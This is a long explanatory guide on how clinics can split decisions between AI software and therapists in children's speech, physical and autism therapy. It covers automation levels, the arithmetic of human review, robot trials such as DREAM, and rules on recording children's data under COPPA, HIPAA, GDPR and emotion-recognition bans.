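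Sometimes these considerations conflict. Statistical rules are better than therapists at predicting which clients will get worse, but a mistake is serious and the therapist knows more about the child. The clinic can then split the decision by having the software flag children who may get worse and leaving the therapist to decide what to do.

### Four stages and ten levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes engineers' standard way of splitting a decision like this into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In a speech game, the microphone records the boy saying "key", a model classifies the word as right or wrong, a rule picks the next word and the screen shows it.

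An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank describes how far automation goes:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked, or only if it chooses to |
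| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop to levels 6 and 7.

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design mainly by how it affects the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills of the people who work with it, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. A speech therapist who stops listening for speech errors because the software scores them may save an hour a week but gradually get worse at hearing them.

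Distinguishing the stages is useful because similar products can automate different ones. In Speech Motor Chaining, a treatment for children who can't say "r", the therapist rates each attempt and the software uses her ratings to decide when to make practice harder. Tundra Space lists a trial of Speech Motor Chaining with 26 children aged 9 to 17, due to finish in December 2027. In a newer version called ChainingAI, the software also rates the attempts, so the therapist has to know how often its ratings are wrong.

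Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models like this one may not describe how people behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions often fail in real life. For example, a therapist may change the game halfway through a session because the boy yawns, and learn what was wrong from how he reacts to the new one, so she gathers information, chooses and acts all at once. The stages are useful for describing what a product does, but they are a poor guide to how a busy therapist will use it.

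### One episode, decision by decision

Four settings are enough for most clinics. "Therapist alone" means that the software gives no recommendation. "System advises" covers levels 2 to 5, where nothing takes effect without a person. "System acts within set limits" covers levels 6 and 7. "System alone" means that nobody normally looks at the individual result. For the boy with unclear speech and, later, a diagnosis of autism, a reasonable division would be:

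| Decision | Setting | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the waiting list | System advises | The screener can move a child up if the score seems too low |
| Adding up a standard test | System alone | The rules are fixed and anyone can check the sum |
| Transcript of his speech | System advises | The therapist replays the recording, including sounds the software marked as correct |
| Diagnosis | System advises | A wrong label can follow him for years |
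| Goals | System advises | Software can draft the wording, but the family and therapist choose what matters |
| Method | System advises | The therapist knows what he will tolerate |
| Weekly hours | System advises | The therapist writes down her own number first |
| Practice reminders | System alone | A badly timed reminder costs a minute |
| Next word or exercise | System acts within set limits | It chooses from the therapist's list and stops after a set time |
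| Moving from words to sentences | System advises | The therapist listens to a sample first |
| Pausing when he stops responding | System acts within set limits | A needless pause costs little, and he, his parents and the therapist can also stop the session |
| Alarm about abuse or self-harm | System acts within set limits | It can alert a named person but can't close a concern |
| Response to that alarm | Therapist alone | She follows the clinic's child protection procedure |
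| Referral elsewhere | System advises | A missed hearing loss costs far more than a needless hearing test |
| Ending therapy | Therapist alone | She decides with the family, and software may only prompt an earlier review |

A clinic that treats different children should change some of these settings. For example, a physiotherapist treating a girl after hip surgery should give software less freedom to choose the next exercise than a speech therapist might.

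### Four hard cases

**Weekly hours.** Behaviour analysts differ in how many hours of ABA they prescribe, and a child shouldn't get 30 hours instead of 15 because of which analyst his parents saw. That is a fair argument for giving software more influence. But the published model for ABA hours only imitates past prescriptions, so the analyst should write down her number and her reasons before she sees the model's. If the two differ a lot, she can reconsider and tell the parents why she kept or changed her plan. A model would deserve much more weight if researchers had tested it on what happened to children under different hours.

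In speech practice, software can usually raise the difficulty of exercises within limits set by the therapist. For example, she might let it move a child up one step after eight correct attempts out of ten and back down after three failures in a row, with no new sounds and no more than 15 minutes of practice a day. The main danger is that the program will score wrong sounds as correct and move the child up too soon, so the therapist should listen to some recordings herself before the child moves from single words to sentences.

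Physical exercise needs tighter limits. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats AI exercise advice as a matter of safety when it sets an individual's dose or progression, when it concerns an injury, pain or another condition that can make exercise risky, or when the person is likely to follow it before a professional has looked at it. All three apply to the girl recovering from hip surgery at home. Her physiotherapist could let the software change the number of repetitions within a narrow range, but should approve any new movement or extra weight herself.

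**Ending therapy.** A program could count mastered goals and recommend discharge when the boy reaches the last one. That would free a place for another child, and therapists sometimes keep children longer than necessary. But if he loses his new skills three months later, he may have to wait another year for a place. Whether his speech is "good enough" also depends partly on whether he still avoids talking at school. The software can prompt the therapist to review his case when progress levels off. She should also review it on fixed dates, since the software may miss this.

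**Signs of abuse or self-harm.** Delay can be the greatest danger in these cases. If a teenager types at two in the morning that she wants to hurt herself, the program should show a crisis number immediately, without waiting for approval, and alert whoever is on call. An alert about possible abuse must not appear on a tablet that the family shares, because the person hurting the child may read it.

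The software should never be able to close a concern, and staff should not take the absence of an alarm as reassurance. The software also should not report a family to the authorities by itself, because abuse is rare enough in any one week that most alarms will be false, and a mistaken report can do a family great harm. A therapist can ask the child a careful question, consult the clinic's child protection lead and make any report the law requires.

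### When review makes things worse

Many clinics' first instinct is to have a therapist approve every output. Some invented figures show when that improves accuracy. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of right answers that she wrongly overturns. Then

share still wrong after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

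Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but overturns 5% of the right answers. The error rate after review is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 wrong answers and overturns 45 right ones, so reviewing them all leaves only five fewer errors.

If she overturns 10% of the right answers instead, the share of wrong answers is 5% + 9% = 14%, which is worse than the system alone.

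Review reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

e × c > (1 − e) × o, or c/o > (1 − e)/e

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, (1 − e)/e is 9, so the therapist must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve accuracy. If she corrects half the errors, she must overturn fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers. The ratio only has to exceed 2.3 if the system is wrong 30% of the time, but if it is wrong 2% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 49, which few reviewers could manage.

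The better the software gets, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by checking everything. For example, the dermatologists who rated skin lesions were less accurate than the AI even after seeing its advice.

The formula leaves out some good reasons for review. A therapist who reads the outputs may notice that an update has broken the product, and parents can ask her to explain a decision. It also treats every error as equally bad. If the errors she corrects are *h* times as harmful as those she introduces, the condition becomes

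c/o > (1 − e)/(e × h)

With a 10% error rate, the therapist needs a ratio of 1.8 instead of 9 if the mistakes she corrects are five times as harmful as the ones she makes (*h* = 5). If her mistakes are three times as harmful as the ones she corrects, she needs a ratio of 27.

This matters a great deal in screening for danger. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children are at risk, and a program flags 30 of them and 80 who are safe. Counting the 20 at-risk children it missed, it has made 100 errors, or 10%. A reviewer again corrects half the errors and overturns 10% of the right answers.

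| | At-risk children missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Reviewer can change any answer | 13 | 127 | 140 |
| Reviewer can add alarms but not dismiss them | 10 | 167 | 177 |

Both kinds of review increase the total number of errors, but they also find more at-risk children. A reviewer who can change any answer finds seven more children and raises 47 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a child is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm, which few child protection workers would dispute. Preventing her from dismissing alarms finds another three children but adds 40 false alarms, or about 13 for each child. Whether that is worthwhile is less clear, because every false alarm means an awkward conversation with a family, and staff who get too many alarms stop reading them carefully. A clinic could let her dismiss an alarm only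 if a colleague agrees.

### Letting the software hand over uncertain cases

Review is also more useful when it focuses on the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Deferral does this by having the system pass uncertain cases to a person instead of giving an answer. Canvas Dx defers when it returns "indeterminate".

Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases and flags 200 of them as uncertain. Without review, it would get 60 of those 200 wrong and 40 of the other 800, for a total of 100 errors. If a reviewer who corrects half the errors and overturns 10% of the right answers checked all 1,000 cases, 140 would end up wrong. If she checked only the 200 uncertain cases at the same rates, she would correct 30 errors and overturn 14 right answers. That would leave 84 errors in total, and she would have read a fifth as many cases.

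Deferral works only if the program reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A speech model trained mostly on recordings of children with mild difficulties may report high confidence in a wrong judgment about a boy whom strangers can't understand. Before relying on deferral, a clinic should ask the supplier how often the software is wrong when it reports high confidence, with separate figures for children like those the clinic treats.

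A clinic can also use the type of advice to decide who sees it. Pan and colleagues suggest that, before launch, services sort exercise recommendations into those the software can release with standard safeguards, those a professional must confirm, and those that trigger a referral or urgent attention. A reminder to stretch could go straight to a child, the child's physiotherapist would have to confirm a heavier weight, and new chest pain would go to a doctor. Nobody has yet validated this proposal, but it protects against confident mistakes that deferral alone can't prevent.

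### Robots under a therapist's supervision

The DREAM project, which the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019, tried to divide decisions carefully between therapist and system. Its robots for autistic children worked under supervised autonomy, which means that the system runs a session within goals and limits set by a therapist, who can stop it. CORDIS, the Commission's research database, describes robots that act autonomously "for limited periods" under a therapist's supervision.

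Before DREAM, a hidden operator controlled every movement of most therapy robots, which gave people full control but took a lot of staff time. Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues used a therapist-controlled robot in a Dutch trial with 73 children, *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (2021). In the robot group, the therapist operated the robot for the first 15 minutes of each parent-and-child session, then coached the parent without the robot.

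In DREAM, therapists wrote step-by-step scripts for games that practised imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). Cameras and microphones tracked where the child looked, what he did and what he said. The software used this data to estimate his engagement and performance and propose the robot's next action. If he lost interest, it paused the script and tried to re-engage him. The therapist saw each proposal on a screen and could replace it before the robot moved. The engineers also designed a method for the software to learn from her corrections so that she would need to intervene less often.

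The veto was necessary because the software recognised facial expressions correctly only about 64% of the time in realistic conditions. This was partly because children tend to show several emotions at once.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's two randomised trials. The first compared robot-assisted with conventional therapy in 69 children with an average age of 4.4, over 12 sessions in a clinic. The outcomes were equivalent, and the children were significantly more engaged with the robot. The second gave 63 children, with an average age of 5.9, five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes. The outcomes were again equivalent.

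These results are good evidence that a supervised robot can take over part of a session without making it worse. They are weaker evidence that either treatment worked. No group went without therapy, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), so both groups could have improved simply by getting older. Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* reports that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy, so the trials also do not show what would happen without one.

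A child can also enjoy a robot without getting any better with people. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with autistic children in which taking the robot away encouraged them to turn back towards people. Children who kept the robot tended to focus on it, and less of what they learned carried over to everyday life. That finding comes from the qualitative part of the study, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measured effect. But if a robot chooses its actions to keep a child engaged, nothing in that goal would lead it to recommend its own removal. The therapist should decide when to remove the robot, and ideally set the date before introducing it.

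### Therapists teach, software runs the practice

Speech therapists can divide the work more simply, because learning a sound and practising it are different tasks. A girl who has never made a clear "r" needs someone to show her where to put her tongue. Once she can make the sound some of the time, she needs hundreds of repetitions, which she can do at home with software.

Benway and Preston (2024), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted speech therapy for /ɹ/*, tested this with ChainingAI in five people aged 10 to 19. A human therapist led the first session, which introduced the sound. According to the Syracuse Speech Production Lab's *Leveling Up Your Critical Thinking Part 2* (2024), nine more sessions followed, each with ten minutes of preparation and up to 30 minutes with the AI. The participants got better at saying "r" in words they had not practised. For four of the five, the software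 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The division of work is sensible, but because the study had only five participants and the treatment included human teaching, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

Several larger trials now use similar divisions:

- Children in a trial listed by Syfrah get one lesson a week with a therapist for five weeks. Some also have three AI sessions a week during those weeks, and others have them afterwards.
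- A trial listed in MedPath's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Hybrid and Traditional Speech Therapy* compares a weekly therapist session alone with the same session plus 60 minutes of automated home practice. It aims to enrol 100 children.
- The START trial, listed by Decentrialz, tests AI-guided home practice after children have finished an earlier study. In that study, which McAllister, Preston and colleagues (2025) describe in *Protocol for visual-acoustic intervention with service delivery in-person and via telepractice*, qualified therapists give 20 sessions in which the child watches a live display of her speech and tries to match a model "r".

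The comparison of simultaneous and later AI practice is particularly useful for deciding when a child should start using the software. If the children who start straight away do worse, therapists should wait until a child can produce the sound reliably.

Older products paid less attention to the therapist's role. *AI-Based Automated Speech Therapy Tools for persons with Speech Sound Disorders* (Deka, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 24 studies and found that most proposed fully automated tools without considering what therapists or parents should do. Only four compared the tool with human experts. One of those four gives some support for letting software draft more than the next word, since over 90% of the therapy plans from the SPELTA system were as good as or better than what therapists would have written.

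In physical rehabilitation, some designers leave even the difficulty of an exercise to the therapist. In *Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) describe AiBle, an exoskeleton (a powered frame worn on the arm) for adults recovering from a stroke. The device sends its measurements and suggestions to the therapist, who asks the patient how the exercise feels, makes her own assessment and then decides with the patient's approval. Zhang and colleagues worry that a therapist who gets used to trusting the suggestions could hand over control without meaning to.

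The same arrangement would suit many children, because pain and fear matter as much as the sensor readings. But a six-year-old may say an exercise feels fine just to please the adult, so his physiotherapist also has to watch his face and ask his parents how he was that evening.

Writing tasks divide differently because the therapist can see the whole result before the child does. AdaptED Stories drafts illustrated stories that prepare autistic children for situations such as a visit to the dentist. The tool, described in *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (Enkhjargal, Lalwani and Salam, 2026), lets a practitioner review and edit all the text and pictures first. Its designers made practitioners the main authors of the stories partly because earlier work suggested that parents' priorities can conflict with the aims of therapy. For example, a parent may want a story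 that stops a boy flapping his hands at the dentist, while his therapist sees that the flapping keeps him calm.

### What families, children and therapists want

Parents mostly want software to fit around their lives and a person to stay in charge. *Pathways to family-centered healthcare* (Filogna, Arras and colleagues, 2025) describes an online workshop with nine Italian families of children with cerebral palsy affecting one side of the body. Several parents liked the idea of automatic reminders, but one said that her child sometimes needs more breaks than planned. Another asked how far to trust an AI that suggests new exercises: "What if it makes a mistake?" A third said that "a thinking person" should always filter what AI produces.

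Based on these discussions, the researchers recommend that future systems adjust therapy schedules and recommendations automatically, so that parents need not keep changing the settings. That goes further than some parents asked for. One mother said that nobody should move her child's therapy appointments, because all her other arrangements would fall apart.

A therapist can give families most of this flexibility without handing treatment decisions to the software. She might let it move Tuesday's 15 minutes of practice to Wednesday or split them into three short sessions. If the family misses half the week's practice, the software can ask whether the plan is too much for them and report the answer to her, but it shouldn't lower the target on its own. Lowering the target changes the child's dose of therapy, and the reason for the missed practice may be very useful to her.

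Parents of children with a serious inflammatory illness gave similar answers in 14 interviews in Istanbul for Aleksandrova-Yankulovska, Thiemicke and colleagues' *Qualitative study on ethics in paediatric Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) research* (2025). Almost all wanted doctors to make the decisions. One parent disagreed about the future, comparing AI to 100 doctors consulting on one patient. The parents also differed over whose opinion should count more when a child and parent disagree, so a clinic can't assume that a parent's preference settles the matter for the child.

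Evidence from children is mostly about whether they like the technology. In *Adherence and acceptability of a robot-assisted Pivotal Response Treatment protocol*, autistic children aged three to eight gave the robot high ratings in 79.4% of sessions. Their parents rated its added value at 84.8 out of 100 on average, and lower ratings were related to the robot's inflexible behaviour. But one mother in *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* said that her daughter was frightened of the robot at the first meeting "and still is". A high average rating is no reason to continue with that girl, and any child's fear or refusal should be enough to stop a session, regardless of the software's session plan.

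A device's popularity with adults is also a poor guide to whether a clinic should buy it. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* found that 58% of 123 caregivers, professionals and autistic adults were highly accepting of robot therapy, but the group as a whole preferred the same training on a tablet. A clinic may be able to offer families the option they prefer on a much cheaper device.

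Therapists tend to welcome help but want to keep the decision. The DREAM team interviewed four therapists, who found the system useful but wanted more accurate recognition and simpler controls. In *Artificial Intelligence for Psychological Treatment Selection*, Lees (2026) interviewed 12 clinicians and seven patients from a trial in which an algorithm helped choose the therapy for depression. Those who had used it felt that it improved decisions and made them more confident, and the clinicians recommended continued human involvement. Their confidence suggests that therapists would use such a tool, but it is not evidence that the tool's choices are right, since the clinicians in the autism experiment were just as confident when their tool was wrong.

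### Waiting lists and the price of strict limits

The best argument against strict limits is that they protect children who already have a therapist but disadvantage those who don't. Deka and colleagues cite a report that up to 70% of speech therapists have waiting lists. EMJ's *Social Robot Therapy for Autism Treatment Shows Promise* suggests that portable robots could shorten waits where specialists are scarce. Nina Benway, one of ChainingAI's developers, says in Syracuse University's *Researchers’ Artificial Intelligence-Based Speech Sound Therapy Software Wins $2.5M NIH Grant* that therapy works but that it is unclear whether learners get enough of it.

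In a hypothetical example, a therapist with 30 hours a week for children can treat 30 children if she sees each for an hour every week. If she sees each child every second week and software runs the practice in between, she can treat 60. But if she also spends ten minutes a week checking each child's recordings, each child takes 40 minutes of her week and she can treat only 45. The checking keeps 15 children on the waiting list, and a clinic that requires it should be able to say what benefit justifies their wait.

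A clinic can reduce the therapist's workload by choosing quicker checks. If the software passes her only the uncertain recordings and she spends three minutes a week per child on them, she can treat 54 children. The decisions that most need her judgement also take little of her time. Setting a child's goals, reviewing the child's therapy hours and deciding when to end therapy might take two hours over six months, while approving every word in the child's game could take that long in a week.

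The promised saving in therapist time is also still unproven. Trials that add home practice to a weekly session can show whether children learn more, but not whether they would do as well with half as many sessions. In DREAM, a therapist still supervised the robots. These trials weren't designed to test whether a clinic can cut its therapists' hours, so they don't justify doing so.

For a child on the waiting list, though, the alternative to software is often nothing, and it would be wrong to hold back a low-risk practice game until a therapist has time to supervise every session. A clinic could offer him one short appointment, in which the therapist would check his hearing history, choose a sound he can already make with help, show his parents how the game works and set a date to look at the results. The software could then run the practice within those limits. It should not tell his parents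 that he no longer needs therapy or take him off the list, because no therapist would be seeing him who could notice if it was wrong.

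## Deciding what data may be collected from a child

When a boy on the waiting list practises at home with a speech game, the company that runs it may receive recordings of his voice and of his parents talking in the next room. By choosing the game, his therapist also chose what the company can learn about the family. This is a clinical decision as well as a legal one, because recording a child can change how he behaves, and whatever a clinic measures tends to become the goal of therapy.

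### How recording and counting change therapy

A four-year-old who notices a camera may perform for it or hide behind his mother. A teenager may stop talking about her stepfather once she learns that software is transcribing the session, which makes the session less useful to her psychotherapist even if the transcript is accurate. Sensors worn on the body are even harder to ignore. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) explains that the DREAM robot project avoided them because autistic children are often sensitive to new clothing and wearable equipment. The engineers fitted cameras to the therapy table instead.

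Counting a child's responses can distort therapy even if the child never notices. In *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) recorded autistic children talking with therapists and classified the children's responses as relevant, irrelevant, repetitive or unresponsive. In one dialogue, the therapist asks which fruit the child would like from a pretend shop, and the child asks for Coke. The researchers labelled this answer irrelevant, but for a child who hardly ever asks for anything, it might have been the best moment of the session.

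If a clinic tracked the share of a child's answers that were relevant, a therapist could raise that share by asking easier questions, such as whether apples are red or yellow. The child would then get less practice at saying what he wants.

### What each kind of data reveals

Most recordings contain more than the therapist needs, and there is often a lighter way to get the same information.

| Data | What it can help decide | What else it can reveal | A lighter measure |
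|---|---|---|---|
| Session audio | Which sounds to practise | Family secrets, other people's names, the therapist's own mistakes | A recording of 20 test words |
| Video | Whether a way of moving or playing has changed | Faces, bruises, other children in the room | A short clip of the legs only |
| Movement sensors | How much a child uses a weak arm | Sleep, daily routine, when the family is out | Wearing the sensor only during exercises |
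| Gaze tracking | Whether he follows another person's attention | Signs of autism in a child without a diagnosis | The therapist's note of whether he looked where she pointed |
| Home recordings | Whether practice at home is working | Arguments, visitors, how the family lives | A log of dates and numbers of attempts |
| Therapist's tallies | When to move to harder work | Little about the family, but something about the therapist's pace | Counting for five minutes instead of the whole session |

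Some data reveal more about a child than parents might expect. Billing and colleagues describe a study by Anzulewicz and colleagues of 82 children aged three to six playing games on a tablet. The 37 autistic children used force in their gestures differently from the other children. A company that stores data on how a child touches the screen could therefore try to work out whether he is autistic, even if his parents only wanted him to practise counting.

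### Six decisions before the first recording

1. The therapist names the treatment decision that the data will serve and the result that would change her mind. A physiotherapist might film a girl on the stairs to decide whether she still needs a splint. If no result would change the plan, there is no clinical reason to film.

2. She chooses the least intrusive measure that is good enough for that decision. Her own tally may be enough to decide when a boy moves to harder words, but she can't replay a tally to check it. Sometimes the recording is kinder, as when a few minutes of phone video spare a baby a long journey to a specialist.

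3. She settles who can switch the device off. The therapist, the parent and the child should all be able to stop it immediately, and stopping should not cost the child points in a game or end the session.

4. She obtains the parent's consent and the child's assent, which is the child's own agreement, sought in addition to the parent's legal consent. The parent needs to know what the device records, who will receive the recording and for how long. A six-year-old needs to know that the machine keeps what he says, that certain people may listen to it and that he can say no.

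5. She sets a deletion date. The clinic may have to keep its treatment notes for years, but it can often delete the audio once she has checked the transcript. The supplier has to delete its copies too.

6. She asks separately whether anyone may use the data to train a model. This needs its own form, and a refusal should make no difference to the child's care. Deleting a recording later does not remove what a model has already learned from it, so parents should know that they can't fully undo a yes.

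Refusing to let any recordings of children be used to train AI also has a drawback, because such recordings are scarce and children with unusual speech have the most to gain from better data. A clinic can reasonably invite families to contribute to a well-run study, provided it doesn't hide the invitation in the therapy paperwork.

### When the parent agrees and the child refuses

Suppose a mother signs the consent form, but her son puts a cushion over the microphone. The therapist should stop recording and continue the session, counting his attempts by hand. The count will be somewhat less accurate, but a boy trying to hide from a microphone would not have given a normal sample of his speech anyway.

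Children with few words refuse in other ways, for example by pulling off a sensor, turning away or falling silent whenever the recording light comes on. A therapist who knows the child can usually tell refusal from ordinary restlessness, and when she can't, she should treat the behaviour as refusal. She may ask again another day, or let the child work the recorder's switch and listen to his own voice. A child who has agreed may later change his mind, so she should ask at every session.

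The one exception is that a short measurement can be justified despite a child's objection if treatment would be unsafe without it and no gentler method will do. For example, a physiotherapist may need to measure how much weight a girl puts on her leg after hip surgery before letting her run. The same reasoning applies when doctors, with the parent's consent, carry out a necessary examination that a child dislikes. It can't justify recording a child against his will for research, for training a model or to save the therapist paperwork, because he gets too little in return.

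If the child is happy to wear the sensor but the parent refuses, the clinic should not use it.

### What US law requires

The Illinois Act requires a family's written consent for recorded or transcribed sessions, and the family must first be told in writing that the therapist will use AI and for what specific purpose. Consent must also be specific and revocable. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count, and neither does closing a pop-up window. A sentence in the middle of a clinic's registration pack would therefore probably not count either. A legal representative can sign for a child, and the Act does not require anyone to ask the child.

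For apps, the main federal rule is the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), usually called COPPA. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amended version. The rule applies to commercial online services, including mobile apps and internet-connected devices, that are directed to children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting data from children under 13. It protects any audio or video file that contains a child's voice or image, as well as voiceprints and gait patterns that software can use to recognise the child.

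A company needs a parent's consent before it collects these data. It needs separate consent to disclose them to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission has stated that disclosure for training AI is not integral. The company may not keep the data indefinitely or demand more data from a child than a game reasonably needs. The law firm Finnegan puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

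The rule also lets a company collect a child's voice recording without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately. A speech game that scores how a child says "key" and then deletes the recording might qualify, but it would not if it stored the recording for a therapist.

COPPA leaves large gaps for therapy:

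- It protects information that a company collects online from the child, so a questionnaire that his mother fills in about him falls outside it.
- It does not apply to most nonprofit organisations or to teenagers aged 13 and over.
- The separate consent concerns third parties, so a company that trains its own model can ask for permission in the same form as everything else.
- A note-taking product for therapists is not directed to children, so it may fall outside the rule unless its maker knows that it is collecting data from a child under 13.
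- The Commission proposed rules on when a school may consent in place of parents, but did not adopt them because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own privacy rules.

Health privacy law fills some of these gaps. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health care providers and the companies that handle health information for them. HIPAA usually covers a speech game that a clinic supplies as part of treatment, but usually not the same game if a parent finds and downloads it herself. In a public school, education privacy law usually covers the therapist's records instead.

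HIPAA limits collection less than many parents assume. A clinic can use a child's information for treatment without asking for consent each time. A supplier can remove the identifying details and reuse the data for its own purposes if its contract with the clinic allows this, so the clinic should check the contract before buying. Parents can also generally read their child's record, so if a clinic files a full transcript of a girl's therapy there and she talked about her father, he may be able to read it.

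### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection, so a clinic needs a specific legal ground to use them, such as providing care under professional secrecy or the family's explicit consent. The clinic must collect only the data its purpose requires and delete them when that purpose ends. Training a supplier's model is a different purpose from treating a child's speech, so the supplier needs its own legal basis for the training.

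The GDPR's parental consent rule covers only online services that are offered directly to a child and rely on consent. A parent must give that consent if the child is under 16, or under a lower limit of at least 13 where a country has set one. Whether a 14-year-old can refuse a recording in a clinic depends on national health law. The GDPR does not require a young child's assent, so a clinic that wants to respect a young child's refusal needs its own written policy.

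### Software that detects emotions

The Illinois ban on letting AI detect emotions or mental states makes no exception for any kind of data, so it appears to cover software that labels a written transcript "anxious" as well as software that reads faces. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt approved clinical research at academic medical centres from the Act's prohibitions. The exemption would expire in 2030.

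The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite two concerns: the science behind such systems is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and pupils and workers are in a vulnerable position. Experience in children's therapy gives some support to the first concern. Billing and colleagues left facial expressions out of the public DREAM dataset because the software's readings of them were relatively unreliable.

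The EU ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, or emotions inferred from written text. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses only if the product is a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU device rules. It does not cover general monitoring of stress. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary on the ban, adds that the purpose must be healthcare for the person concerned, such as diagnosis or treatment.

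Suppose a licensed clinical social worker at a school in Illinois and a psychologist at a school in Ireland are considering the same four tools.

| Tool | Illinois | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software that labels a pupil's face "anxious" during therapy | Banned | Banned unless it is a CE-marked medical device used to treat that pupil |
| Software that labels a pupil's typed diary "sad" | Banned | Outside the ban, because it uses only text |
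| A dashboard that shows a whole class's mood from camera images | Banned | Banned |
| Glasses that tell an autistic pupil what other people's faces express | Probably banned | Unclear |

The glasses are the hardest case. Superpower Glass, a device of this kind, improved autistic children's social communication in its trial, yet the Illinois wording would probably stop the social worker from using it. In Ireland, a regulator could decide that the medical exception does or does not apply, because the pupil wearing the glasses is the patient but the software infers the emotions of his classmates, who are not patients.

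The Illinois ban depends on the therapist's licence, so it would not cover a speech therapist in the same school as the psychologist. The EU ban covers both of them because it depends on the place. The speech therapist could break it without thinking of her software as an emotion detector, because the European Commission counts monitoring pupils' attention or engagement as emotion recognition. A robot that estimates a child's engagement, as DREAM's did, might therefore need the medical exception in a school but not in a clinic, where permitted emotion recognition counts as high-risk.

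The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a transcription tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function. A school can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a tool without that function. The Forum also notes that a tool outside the ban may still breach the GDPR.

### Two collections of recordings from autism therapy

Researchers who reuse therapy data face the same choices as a clinic, but the consequences last longer because other people receive copies of the data. The DREAM dataset and the recordings by Lai and colleagues show two ways of making those choices.

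| | DREAM | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 61, aged three to six, in Romania | 83, about five years old on average, from five autism centres in China |
| Original recordings | 306 hours of therapy, with five cameras | Audio of 2,071 dialogues |
| Who agreed | At least one parent | Parents and children |
| What the dataset contains | Upper-body movement, head position, gaze, age in months, gender, first autism assessment scores, therapy type and task, date and time | 764 written dialogues, labelled by the therapist's strategy and the child's type of response |
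| What the researchers withheld or removed | Video, audio, facial expressions, performance in therapy | Names, and addresses more precise than the city |
| Terms | Free to copy and adapt for non-commercial use | Non-commercial research only, with no attempts to identify anyone |

The DREAM team withheld the video and audio because the parents had consented to scientific use of the data only in anonymous form. It also withheld the data on performance in therapy because it had not yet published the trial's results, but it may release those data later.

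The remaining details could still identify a child. Only nine of the 61 children were girls. If their ages were spread evenly over four years, seven or eight of the nine would share their age in months with no other girl. The dataset also gives the date and time of each session, so a neighbour who remembers driving a girl to therapy one Tuesday morning might be able to find her autism scores. The standard US method of removing identifiers from health records would have kept only the year of each session. The licence can't be revoked for anyone who follows its terms, so a parent who changes her mind can't recall the copies.

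Lai and colleagues report "full informed consent from both parents and children". It is good that they asked the children, which the DREAM paper does not mention. But some children in Lai's study had a language age of just over two, and the average was under four. A child at that level can agree to a recorder in the room but can't understand what it means to train a language model. The therapist also carried the recorder in a chest pocket, where it picked up clear sound but was easy for a child to forget.

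The team paid 31 volunteers to transcribe and check the recordings of these conversations. It then gave text from real dialogues to GPT-4o to see how closely the model's replies matched the therapists', and had models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI judge the results. A consent form that mentions only "research use" would not lead most parents to expect so many people and companies to handle their child's conversations.

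The same study offers some evidence on how much a model gains from real children's words. The researchers trained small language models on real dialogues, on artificial ones from their own system and on artificial ones from plain GPT-4o, then scored how well each model's choice of teaching strategies matched the therapists'. One model scored 69.0 out of 100 after training on real dialogues, 66.0 with the team's artificial ones and 62.8 with GPT-4o's. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without training the model on every user's sessions. But the team based its artificial children on statistics from the real ones, so some families still had to contribute data.

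### A note-taker in play therapy with a six-year-old

A clinic wants software that records each session and drafts the therapist's notes. One of its play therapists sees a six-year-old girl whose parents are separating and who has stopped sleeping alone. The girl says little about this, but she plays with toy animals for most of the hour.

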